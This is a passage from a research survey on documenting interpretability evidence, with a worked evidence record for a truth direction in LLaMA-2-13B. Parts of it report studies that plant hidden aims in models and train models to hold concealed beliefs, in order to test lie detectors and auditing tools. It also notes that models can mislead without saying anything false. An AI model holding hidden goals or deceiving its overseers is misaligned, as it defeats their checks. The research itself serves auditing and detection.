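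Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap (95% interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims and two rungs for 12.4%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the gaps. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in applied papers. Joshi and colleagues praise some papers for careful wording, including Google DeepMind's report on the Gemini probes, which describes how well the probes perform and makes no claims about how the model works.

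Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main results with some human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims again. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5's figure fell to 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Agreement on the claims' rungs was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. Checking 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of them, mostly about where in the paper the claim appeared.

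Researchers also disagree about what words such as "encodes" mean. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many use it informally to mean that a probe can read the property. Their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim, but their survey's codebook treats it as counterfactual, so an author could follow the checklist and still have a gap of two rungs in the survey. The annotators also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap depended only on conventional wording, the overall rate fell to 47%.

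Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how easily readers could read too much into a claim, not of how many findings are wrong. For example, one paper had a gap because it claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, even though several groups had replicated its findings. Verbs are a poor guide to the evidence, so an audit record should describe the experiment itself.

### Five disclosure requirements

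Lin and Liu borrow their proposed standard from econometrics. Suppose economists compare the wages of people who took a training course with the wages of people who did not. The difference measures the effect of the course only if, among people with similar backgrounds, those who took it would otherwise have earned the same as those who did not. Stating this assumption gives readers something specific to dispute. Lin and Liu want authors who make causal claims about neural networks to do five things:

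1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to establish it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it failed, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions were false.

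Lin and Liu apply this to the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. The circuit's discoverers would have had to assume that it contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate a parallel pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu criticise the discoverers for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' objection about parallel pathways. This criticism is unfair because the objection appeared a year after the circuit paper. But if the paper had listed the assumption, other researchers might have tested it sooner.

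Lin and Liu also list what the most common measures leave untested. The last column below adds cases from earlier sections.

| Method | Usual measure | Untested assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The effect uses the model's normal route, and the circuit is complete | A patch works through a dormant coordinate |
| SAE steering | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own units and cannot be split | An "Einstein" feature splits into "scientist", "Germany" and others |
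| Causal abstraction | Interchange-intervention accuracy | The search found a real match between the network and the causal model | A false carry variable passes the test in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of removing the property | The property is in one place, and the ablation removes all of it | Information remains in a form that linear probes cannot find |

### Estimands and equivalent hypotheses

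Joshi and colleagues ask authors to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a paper's question. "How accurately can a probe read plurality from layer 8?" and "How much does the output change if we patch layer 8's MLP?" have different estimands, although two papers might both summarise their answers as "layer 8 handles plurality".

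The intervention class is the set of changes to the activations that the claim depends on. If a researcher added a direction at strengths from 1 to 3, the result does not establish the effect of adding it at strength 10 or of removing the direction.

The equivalence class contains every hypothesis that the evidence cannot distinguish. Suppose a researcher finds that two coordinates, a and b, together predict whether a model will refuse a request. The rotated coordinates

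a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2

contain the same information, so they predict refusals equally well. The evidence supports a claim about the plane, but it does not justify labelling one axis "harmful" and the other "rude".

Joshi and colleagues also recommend treating the variable, the label and the set of contrasting examples as a unit. An auditor who receives the variable and label without the examples cannot tell which other labels the data could have ruled out.

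How precisely the evidence must identify a representation depends on its use. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is enough to know the activations up to an invertible linear map and a shift, because these preserve whether a linear boundary can separate two classes. Steering may require only the right subspace, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual directions within it. The plane in the example could therefore be used to flag refusals even if nobody can interpret its axes.

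Their one-page checklist prompts authors to state the estimand, the rungs of the method and the claim, the alternatives that remain, the settings they varied, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, authors must add an experiment or weaken the claim.

### The Mechanistic Validity criteria

The Mechanistic Validity website lists 27 criteria under five headings. Construct validity concerns whether the proposed variable is a coherent idea that evidence could refute. Internal validity covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity, and external validity covers how far and how predictably an intervention works. Measurement validity is about whether repeating the procedure gives the same result, and interpretive validity is about whether the label goes beyond the evidence.

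The site's *Case Study* on SAE features rates them weak under all five headings. Its overall verdict is between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", the two lowest levels on its scale. The strongest features come close to "Causally suggestive". For example, increasing the activation of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature reliably makes the model write about the bridge. The only evidence for most features in a dictionary is a label and the examples that activate them most, which is circular.

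Researchers have not run some basic tests on even the best features. *Case Study* describes what typically happens when they set a strong feature to multiples of its usual activation. At the usual level, the output shifts slightly towards the feature's topic. At five times that level, the effect is obvious, and at ten times or more, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. The most impressive demonstrations therefore use activations well outside the normal range, and researchers rarely measure what else changes. For a feature labelled "deception", they would also need to check that it stays inactive on sarcasm and fiction, and that increasing it does not simply make the model less accurate.

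The verdict applies to SAE features as a class, and *Case Study* does not claim that the features are wrong. Many of the low ratings reflect tests that the paper reports as not yet run, although some of this evidence exists. *Case Study* says that researchers have not systematically measured how much dictionaries from different random starts overlap, but Paulo and Belrose did so for Llama 3 8B. Their result supports the low rating for reliability. The discrepancy also shows that a record needs a date and room for corrections.

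Readers can easily miss which absent test matters most in a list of 27 criteria. A much shorter form, called an evidence profile, has three headings. Signal quality covers whether the variable reliably predicts the behaviour, causal validation covers whether changing the variable changes the behaviour, and specificity covers whether the evidence supports the variable's label over related ones.

A direction labelled "planning a cyberattack" could have an AUROC of 0.96 and pass tests of necessity and sufficiency, yet also be active during debugging or legitimate security research because it represents long technical planning of any kind. Those results would still be valid, but the label would be too narrow, and an alarm based on it would flag innocent programmers. The profile would list specificity as incomplete until someone had tested rival labels such as "long technical planning".

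### Separating discovery from confirmation

Researchers should also record which data they used to find a variable and which they used to test it. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) recommend a two-stage procedure. Researchers can first look for candidate variables and the outputs those variables might affect, but should then fix the procedure and test the effects on independent data. This guards against the selection errors that He and colleagues measured in circuit claims. In their own audits, He and colleagues went further and registered each claim with its predicted number of trials.

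Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a variable from interpreting it, because the variables that interest them may not correspond to any human concept. Researchers can specify a direction by its coordinates or by the procedure that finds it, and measure the effects of changing it, before they decide what it means.

This distinction is useful for ordinary concepts too. If a record refers to a direction only as "the deception direction" and someone later corrects the label, readers may not know whether later results concern the same direction. With a neutral identifier, the measurements remain usable when someone proposes a better label. For example, the activation data and intervention results for the feature that tracked the letters "coff" would have remained usable after the label "references to coffee" was dropped.

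### Reusing findings in other models

A record for one model may not apply to another, even a closely related one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes that researchers say in which respect a finding carries over. Components in two models might perform the same function, develop at the same point in training, be in similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or have similar geometry.

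Trott tested two of these with attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He compared nine training runs, each with a different random seed, for each of four Pythia model sizes. In all four sizes, strong heads of this kind tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their positions were less consistent. It is therefore safer to claim that another Pythia model has such heads than to claim that they are in the same layer. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show that they have the same effect on the output across models.

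Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to make feature records reusable in a different way. They train one sparse dictionary jointly on several models, called the reference panel. For each text, an encoder turns the panel's activations into a single list of feature activations, z. Each panel model i has its own decoder Dᵢ, which approximates that model's activations as

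ĥᵢ = Dᵢz.

To add a new model with activations h, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a new decoder D. A second dictionary then describes what is left over:

r = h − Dz.

Each feature's record contains its strength in each model, the passages that activate it most, and a description written by a language model. An auditor can reuse these records instead of labelling a new dictionary for every model. Wu and Che stress that the descriptions are hypotheses that still need testing on new examples and by intervention, so an auditor who reuses a record also inherits any mistake in its description.

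Wu and Che tested this on Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, using a panel of four other models each time. They planted three hidden aims in each model, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six runs, the feature for the planted aim ranked first in the dictionary of leftovers. In the corresponding test, which they ran on Mistral but not Qwen, the highest-ranked relevant feature was 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained on a pair of models.

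This was easier than a blind audit, because they ranked the features by comparing text that showed the planted aim with text that did not. A real auditor would not know which texts to compare. The shared dictionary also left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's, so existing records cover only part of a new model. If every panel model has the same problem, it will look normal in the atlas.

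### Model cards and feature databases

Developers already use one standard form, the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists its nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down by group, ethical considerations, and caveats. A model card describes a whole model, mostly its behaviour, whereas an evidence record would describe one claimed variable. The record could still state an intended use, as a model card does.

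Model cards became popular, but many contained little information. The model-sharing site Hugging Face, for example, called each model's description file a "model card" without checking its contents. Bhat and colleagues examined cards from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, and found that most development teams did not provide meaningful and comprehensive documentation. Details about data collection, explanations of evaluation statistics and concrete ethical measurements were especially scarce.

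The subject matter of feature databases is closer to that of an evidence record. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors. It hosts releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and many independent researchers. Each feature's page shows the passages that activate it most, how often it is active and the output tokens it promotes most. Users can also test the feature on their own text and steer models on the site.

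This makes it easy to find a feature and start testing it. Each page has a permanent link, so an evidence record could use it to identify the feature. But according to *Case Study*, top passages and favoured tokens are insufficient evidence for a label. A high-quality record would also include results on passages chosen to distinguish the label from alternatives.

The newer proposals have not yet been adopted in this way. The papers by Lin and Liu, Joshi and colleagues, Pierucci and colleagues, and Wu and Che are preprints, and the evidence profile is one person's informal suggestion. Lin and Liu address their recommendation to machine learning conferences, which could add it to their existing author checklists. None of these proposals comes from a regulator or a standards body.

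### Fields for an evidence record

The proposals overlap enough to combine into one form. The table below lists each field with the reason for including it, which is a problem that has already come up in research on internal variables.

| Field | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Variable | Model version, layer, token position and formula, with a neutral identifier | Suppressing test recognition affected one snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than another |
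| 2. Claim | The property, the proposed role in producing outputs, and the exact quantity measured | Researchers use "encodes" in several senses |
| 3. Search | How the researchers found the variable, and how many layers, directions and prompts they tried | The best of many candidates may look good by luck |
| 4. Reading tests | Data, source of the labels, controls, and results on new kinds of data | A deception probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.147 on another dataset |
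| 5. Intervention tests | The change, its size, the effects of adding and removing the variable, and random controls | Removing Llama's supposed carry variable hardly affected its arithmetic |
| 6. Side effects | Changes in related properties and unrelated tasks | Erasing one property can damage others |
| 7. Rival labels | Which ones the researchers tested, and which remain possible | A "coffee" feature tracked the letters "coff" |
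| 8. Assumptions | The evidence for each, what would count against it, and what follows if it is false | A patch can work through a route the model does not normally use |
| 9. Confirmation | The data, procedure and predicted cost, fixed before the final test | Reusing the search data can make a false claim pass |
| 10. Scope and use | The models, languages and tasks covered, and the decisions the claim is meant to support | The timing of attention heads carried over between models better than their position |
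| 11. Behavioural comparison | How well inputs and outputs alone answer the same question | Token probabilities detected false denials of hidden goals about as well as a probe |
| 12. Failures and changes | Failed checks, corrections and the date of each | Selected successes do not show how often a method is right |

The behavioural comparison is an addition to the proposals. Without it, a reader could learn that a probe works but not whether looking inside the model was necessary. Any field can be marked "untested", which is often informative.

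Field 8 also prevents researchers from explaining away every failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a valid explanation to make testable predictions. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, which they define as a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Here, accuracy is the probability the explanation assigns to the data. Suppose researchers claim that a feature represents coffee, then add exceptions for "coffin" and "coffer". Each exception improves the fit but makes the explanation more complex. "Words that begin with 'coff'" covers all three words with no exceptions, so it scores better. If the record had listed activity on "coffin" as evidence against the coffee label, the researchers would have had to reconsider the label at the first exception.

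### Is it too early for a form?

Lin and Liu say their requirements do not impose a particular theory of causation, and that authors only need to state the assumptions already built into their experiments. This is their reply to the objection that the field is too young for formal standards. They also exempt papers that make no causal claims, which would include much engineering work.

This is a good reply about assumptions, but a weaker one about standard vocabulary. Joshi and colleagues placed "encodes" on two different rungs within one appendix, so a form that required authors to choose a rung might create false precision. Fields for what the researchers changed and measured would remain useful even if the terminology changed. A record can omit the rung because a reader can infer it from the experiment.

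### Would authors fill it with boilerplate?

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill a required section with stock phrases, and suggest that reviewers look for substantive assumptions and real tests. For example, an author could write "we assume that our intervention is valid" about any experiment. The history of model cards suggests this is a serious risk, especially if nobody checks the contents.

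Better reminders may improve documentation. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that reminds data scientists to document a model while they are developing it. In a study with 16 participants, those who used the tool thought more deliberately about the model's context and about ethical concerns. This small laboratory study does not show that such reminders would work over years of ordinary use.

Specific questions are also harder to answer with stock phrases. "How many directions did you try?" requires a number, and "Which rival label did you test?" requires a name and a result. Someone else can check both answers against the code. Authors can still leave out inconvenient results, which is one reason to set the procedure before the final test.

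### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers doubt that auditors need to know what a variable represents. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a measurable task where success would mean progress towards the real goal, and judge methods by their results on it. A method that catches more harmful requests would then be better, whatever its features mean. This approach avoids improving reconstruction scores or automated label scores that may reveal little about the model.

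Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task matters only if it carries over to the real one. The same success could have several internal explanations, and under some of them it would not hold in new conditions. For example, probes on SAE features have failed when the data changed. Knowing which explanation is right would help a developer predict such failures before deployment.

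Ayonrinde and Jaburi take an intermediate position. They treat fruitfulness, an explanation's success beyond the data it was designed to fit, as one reason to prefer an explanation, alongside others such as simplicity. They count practical usefulness as one form of fruitfulness.

The pragmatic view is convincing when developers can measure the outcome they care about. Google, for example, can test its Gemini probes on new attacks and count the errors. For such a probe, a short record of the data, error rates, scope and comparison with a text monitor would be enough. Identifying the variable would not guarantee that the probe works in new conditions either, since Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind an identification result may not hold in deployment.

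An auditor needs the full record when nobody can check the outcome directly. For example, if an auditor uses a direction to argue that a model did not suspect a test, there may be no independent evidence of what the model suspected. Good results on staged examples would then carry over only if the direction tracks the same thing in the real case, and the evidence on rival labels, side effects and assumptions has to support that claim.

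## A worked evidence record for the truth direction

Since 2022, researchers have tested the claim that language models represent the truth of statements along a direction. They have used labelled probes, unsupervised methods and interventions, and critics have found several weaknesses in the evidence. The record below covers one specific version of the claim and includes later work on other models as evidence of how far it extends.

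### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used two language models with about 7 billion parameters, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The classifier had three hidden layers, so its success suggested that truth could be read from the activations, but not that it lay along a direction.

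Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the answer word itself no longer separates them. A linear probe then assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two versions are true. Training minimises the average of

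[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever reading scored higher.

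Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both methods failed to generalise in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's data contained statements such as "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negations lowered the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when its training included some other negated sentences.

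CCS builds negation into its loss, but many properties other than truth also reverse when the answer changes. If most people would accept one version and reject the other, a probe for popular acceptance could reach a loss of zero. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying assumption that, once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference is knowledge, but it may be another property.

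### Exact claim, location and data

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with simpler data and a more specific claim. Their statements follow fixed templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and many have a negated version. They studied three LLaMA-2 models. This record uses the 13-billion-parameter model because the location of the truth direction is best documented there.

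To locate the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark gave the model some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations mattered in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The end of the statement is the natural place for a truth variable, since it comes after the whole claim and before the answer. They took their readings from layer 15, at the full stop that ends the statement.

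The direction is the difference between two averages,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ is the average for false ones. The claim is then that, in LLaMA-2-13B, the projection onto θ at the end of a short factual statement is higher if the statement is true, and that the model uses this value when it judges the statement.

A location found in one case may not hold in another. In the 70-billion-parameter model, patching the end of the statement mattered for cities but not for Spanish translations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that truth probes are most accurate in the middle layers of every model tested. This is a useful guide to where to look, but auditors still need to check each case.

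### Reading evidence

Probes trained on one kind of statement often worked on very different kinds. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these transfer results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording. That classifier, trained on city statements and their negations, scored 50% on negated Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 96% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% on the 70-billion-parameter model, so they were not relying on wording alone.

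A wording classifier trained only on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it learns that a large first number means "true". On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's probe was 7% accurate on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate on the 70-billion one. A direction found from a single template may therefore represent something much narrower than truth.

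### Why negation reverses some probes

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negated statements by proposing two directions. They model the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements and is reversed for negated ones.

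It follows that a difference-of-averages probe trained on affirmative statements finds a direction proportional to t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the true and false averages differ along t_G − t_P. The product of the two is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P. It performs at chance on them if the two are equally long, and ranks false negated statements above true ones if t_P is longer.

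At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in its training data. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in several other models, including Gemma-2-27B.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. In layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near zero on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 and transferred well from the middle layers on. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's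 processing. An auditor who tested only layer 7 would have found a probe that was nearly perfect on affirmative statements but would have badly misunderstood what it represented.

A general truth direction may be easier to find in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the affirmative and general directions are more consistent in more capable models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger and colleagues' general direction at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B and reports that it perfectly separates true from false statements, both affirmative and negated.

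### Intervention evidence

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the direction affects the model's verdict by adding θ to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracting it at the end of true ones. They used Spanish translations, which were not in the data used to find θ. P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) usually differs between true and false statements, and the score is the share of that gap that the intervention covers. This is a normalised effect, as in patching.

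| Data used to find the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Number comparisons, both directions | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
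| Number comparisons, both directions | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Pushing along the direction from cities and their negations almost completely reversed the 13-billion-parameter model's verdict. Probe accuracy predicted this effect poorly. The logistic-regression probe trained on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly, but pushing along its direction covered only 7% to 13% of the gap.

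Marks and Tegmark suggest why the methods differ. Suppose truth moves an activation by (2, 0), while an unrelated feature varies widely along (1, 1). Logistic regression may find the direction (1, −1), because the unrelated feature has no effect on that projection. This direction classifies well, and adding (1, −1) to an activation is enough to flip the probe's output. But that addition moves the first coordinate only half as far as truth does, and it also changes the second. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements is (2, 0), which matches the shift caused by truth.

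The last row of the table is a problem for the claim. Its direction came from nonfactual text in which the final token was either the model's most likely choice or its hundredth most likely. Pushing along this direction still covered 70% of the gap from false to true. In the Spanish dataset, a statement's truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, so the test could not separate the two well.

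A better test would use the negated Spanish statements, where this correlation is −0.89. Adding θ should move the model's verdict towards TRUE if θ represents truth, but towards FALSE if it represents likelihood, which later layers combine with the word "not". Marks and Tegmark report neither this test nor one that removes the direction to see whether the model can still judge statements.

### Specificity and rival explanations

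The hypothesis that the direction represents likely text explains the readings much less well than the interventions. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text were accurate on Spanish translations, but did worse than guessing on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country to complete "The city of Paris is not in", so a variable for likelihood would mark that false statement as true. A related hypothesis is that the direction represents close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". Marks and Tegmark think some layers may represent this association before the model has computed whether the statement is true.

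The direction may still represent whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark say that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" because their statements are all simple and uncontroversial. Testing on popular misconceptions could distinguish truth from common belief, but only if the model knows the right answers. Otherwise, a high reading for a misconception might show only that the model is mistaken.

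Another rival explanation applies to probes trained on conversations in which the model follows an instruction to lie or tell the truth. If the model always obeys, the instructed answer and the truth determine each other, and the probe might be detecting either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that such a probe can fail in a new context while truth is still linearly readable. Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem by finding θ from statements given without instructions.

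The field for the intervention's specificity is empty because the experiment measured only the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. It did not test whether the intervention also changes the model's grammar, its knowledge of Spanish or its answers to unrelated questions.

### Four standards for belief

Truth and belief differ, since a model can believe something false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

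Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right about matters where the model should have true beliefs. The reasoning is that if beliefs help to explain a model's success, many of them must be true. The truth direction meets this standard well for simple facts. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where the truth matches popular and expert opinion.

Coherence requires that a statement and its negation get opposite readings, that rephrasing a statement changes its reading little, and that the method extends to combinations of statements. The general direction passes many of the tests with "not", "and" and "or". It is less clear that its readings stay stable under rewording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth readings degrade under superficial changes to the input, even when the model normally answers correctly. *Truth-value judgment in language models*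 (2024) found that irrelevant context can noticeably shift a sentence's reading. A binary probe also has to classify every statement as true or false, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model may have too little support for either answer.

Uniformity means that the same way of reading works across subjects. A direction that reverses between topics would fail, even if it separated true from false perfectly within each. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple city facts transferred to negations and pairs of facts but much less well to counting. On statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on that task had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Information about the answer was therefore present, but along a different direction.

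The evidence is worse for a related property, the correctness of a model's own answers. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that directions for correctness are nearly perpendicular across tasks, and that training on a mixture of tasks does not solve the problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, whose probes transferred between several kinds of truth, proposes that general and domain-specific directions coexist. It also reports that the domain-specific directions are better for changing behaviour. One possible reason is that a general direction is a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output.

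Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical matter. If researchers could predict which layer or direction to read for each kind of statement, a variable whose layer or direction changes might still count as uniform.

Use requires that the model rely on the representation as it would on a belief. The TRUE and FALSE experiment is evidence for this, but a belief should affect more than the verdicts a model reports. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" made the model choose the newspaper, the representation would be guiding a decision. *Truth-value judgment in language models* provides related evidence that moving a premise along the direction partly determined the reading of a related conclusion. The record has no evidence on whether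 θ guides decisions like the one about the umbrella, so that field is also empty.

### When the direction and the answer disagree

A truth direction is most useful to an auditor when it conflicts with the model's output. On simple facts the two usually agree, because the model has learned the answer and outputs it.

Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one to create a disagreement between a model's answers and its internal representations. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8% using representations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% using those from its decoder, which writes the answer.

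The labels show that the encoder reading was more often right, but not that the model gave false answers while representing them as false. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect to wrongly answered ones. Burns and colleagues therefore suggest that the unfamiliar format may have caused the errors.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) addressed this problem by training 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. He checked the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and confirmed that they carried over to new tasks. His lie detectors detected ordinary prompted lies better in more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities was much less accurate. A monitor that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected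 beliefs that were visible there. These detectors were not Marks and Tegmark's θ, but the result is a reason not to assume that success on simple facts or prompted lies carries over to concealed beliefs.

Asking the model is also a strong alternative to using the truth direction. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models classifying their own statements as truthful or not achieved an average AUROC of 0.82, including on lies the researchers had trained them to tell. Training a model to be honest and using it as the classifier raised this to 0.88.

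When the direction and the model's answer disagree about a known fact, an auditor can check which is correct, but finding out which reflects the model's belief requires other behaviour that depends on the same fact. Suppose a model says that a bridge is safe while its reading for "the bridge is safe" is low. The auditor could ask it to plan a route, set an insurance premium and advise a lorry driver, without mentioning safety. If the model treats the bridge as unsafe each time, and raising the reading reverses this, the direction is the better guide to what the model believes. If the model treats the bridge as safe whatever the reading, the direction is probably tracking something else.

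### The completed record

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The projection onto θ is higher for true statements, and the model uses it to judge them | Filled |
| Location | Layer 15 for readings, at the full stop; the interventions covered a group of activations at the end of the statement | Filled for LLaMA-2-13B |
| Model and data | LLaMA-2-13B; θ from statements about cities and their negations | Filled |
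| Reading evidence | 96% accuracy on negated Spanish translations, against 50% from wording alone | Filled |
| Intervention evidence | Pushes along θ covered 85% to 97% of the gap between true and false verdicts | Filled for adding and subtracting θ; **empty** for removing it |
| Specificity | The readings are not explained by likely text | Partly filled; **empty** for side effects of the intervention |
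| Rival explanations | Likely text could explain part of the intervention result | Partly filled; **empty** for "commonly believed" and "verifiable" |
| Assumptions | The difference of averages isolates one property; the push uses the model's normal route | Stated; **empty** for a test of the normal route |
| Scope | Short, uncontroversial English statements | Filled for verdicts; **empty** for decisions and for lies the model chooses to tell |
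| Strongest claim justified | At this location, θ separates true from false statements across several templates, and pushing along it changes the model's stated verdict on Spanish translations | Filled |

The last entry doesn't use the word "represents" because the rival explanations listed under specificity haven't been ruled out. It also doesn't cover language models in general. Similar directions exist in other models, but their layer, response to negation and effect on the output each need separate tests. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, so even a perfect truth variable would be of limited use against deception.
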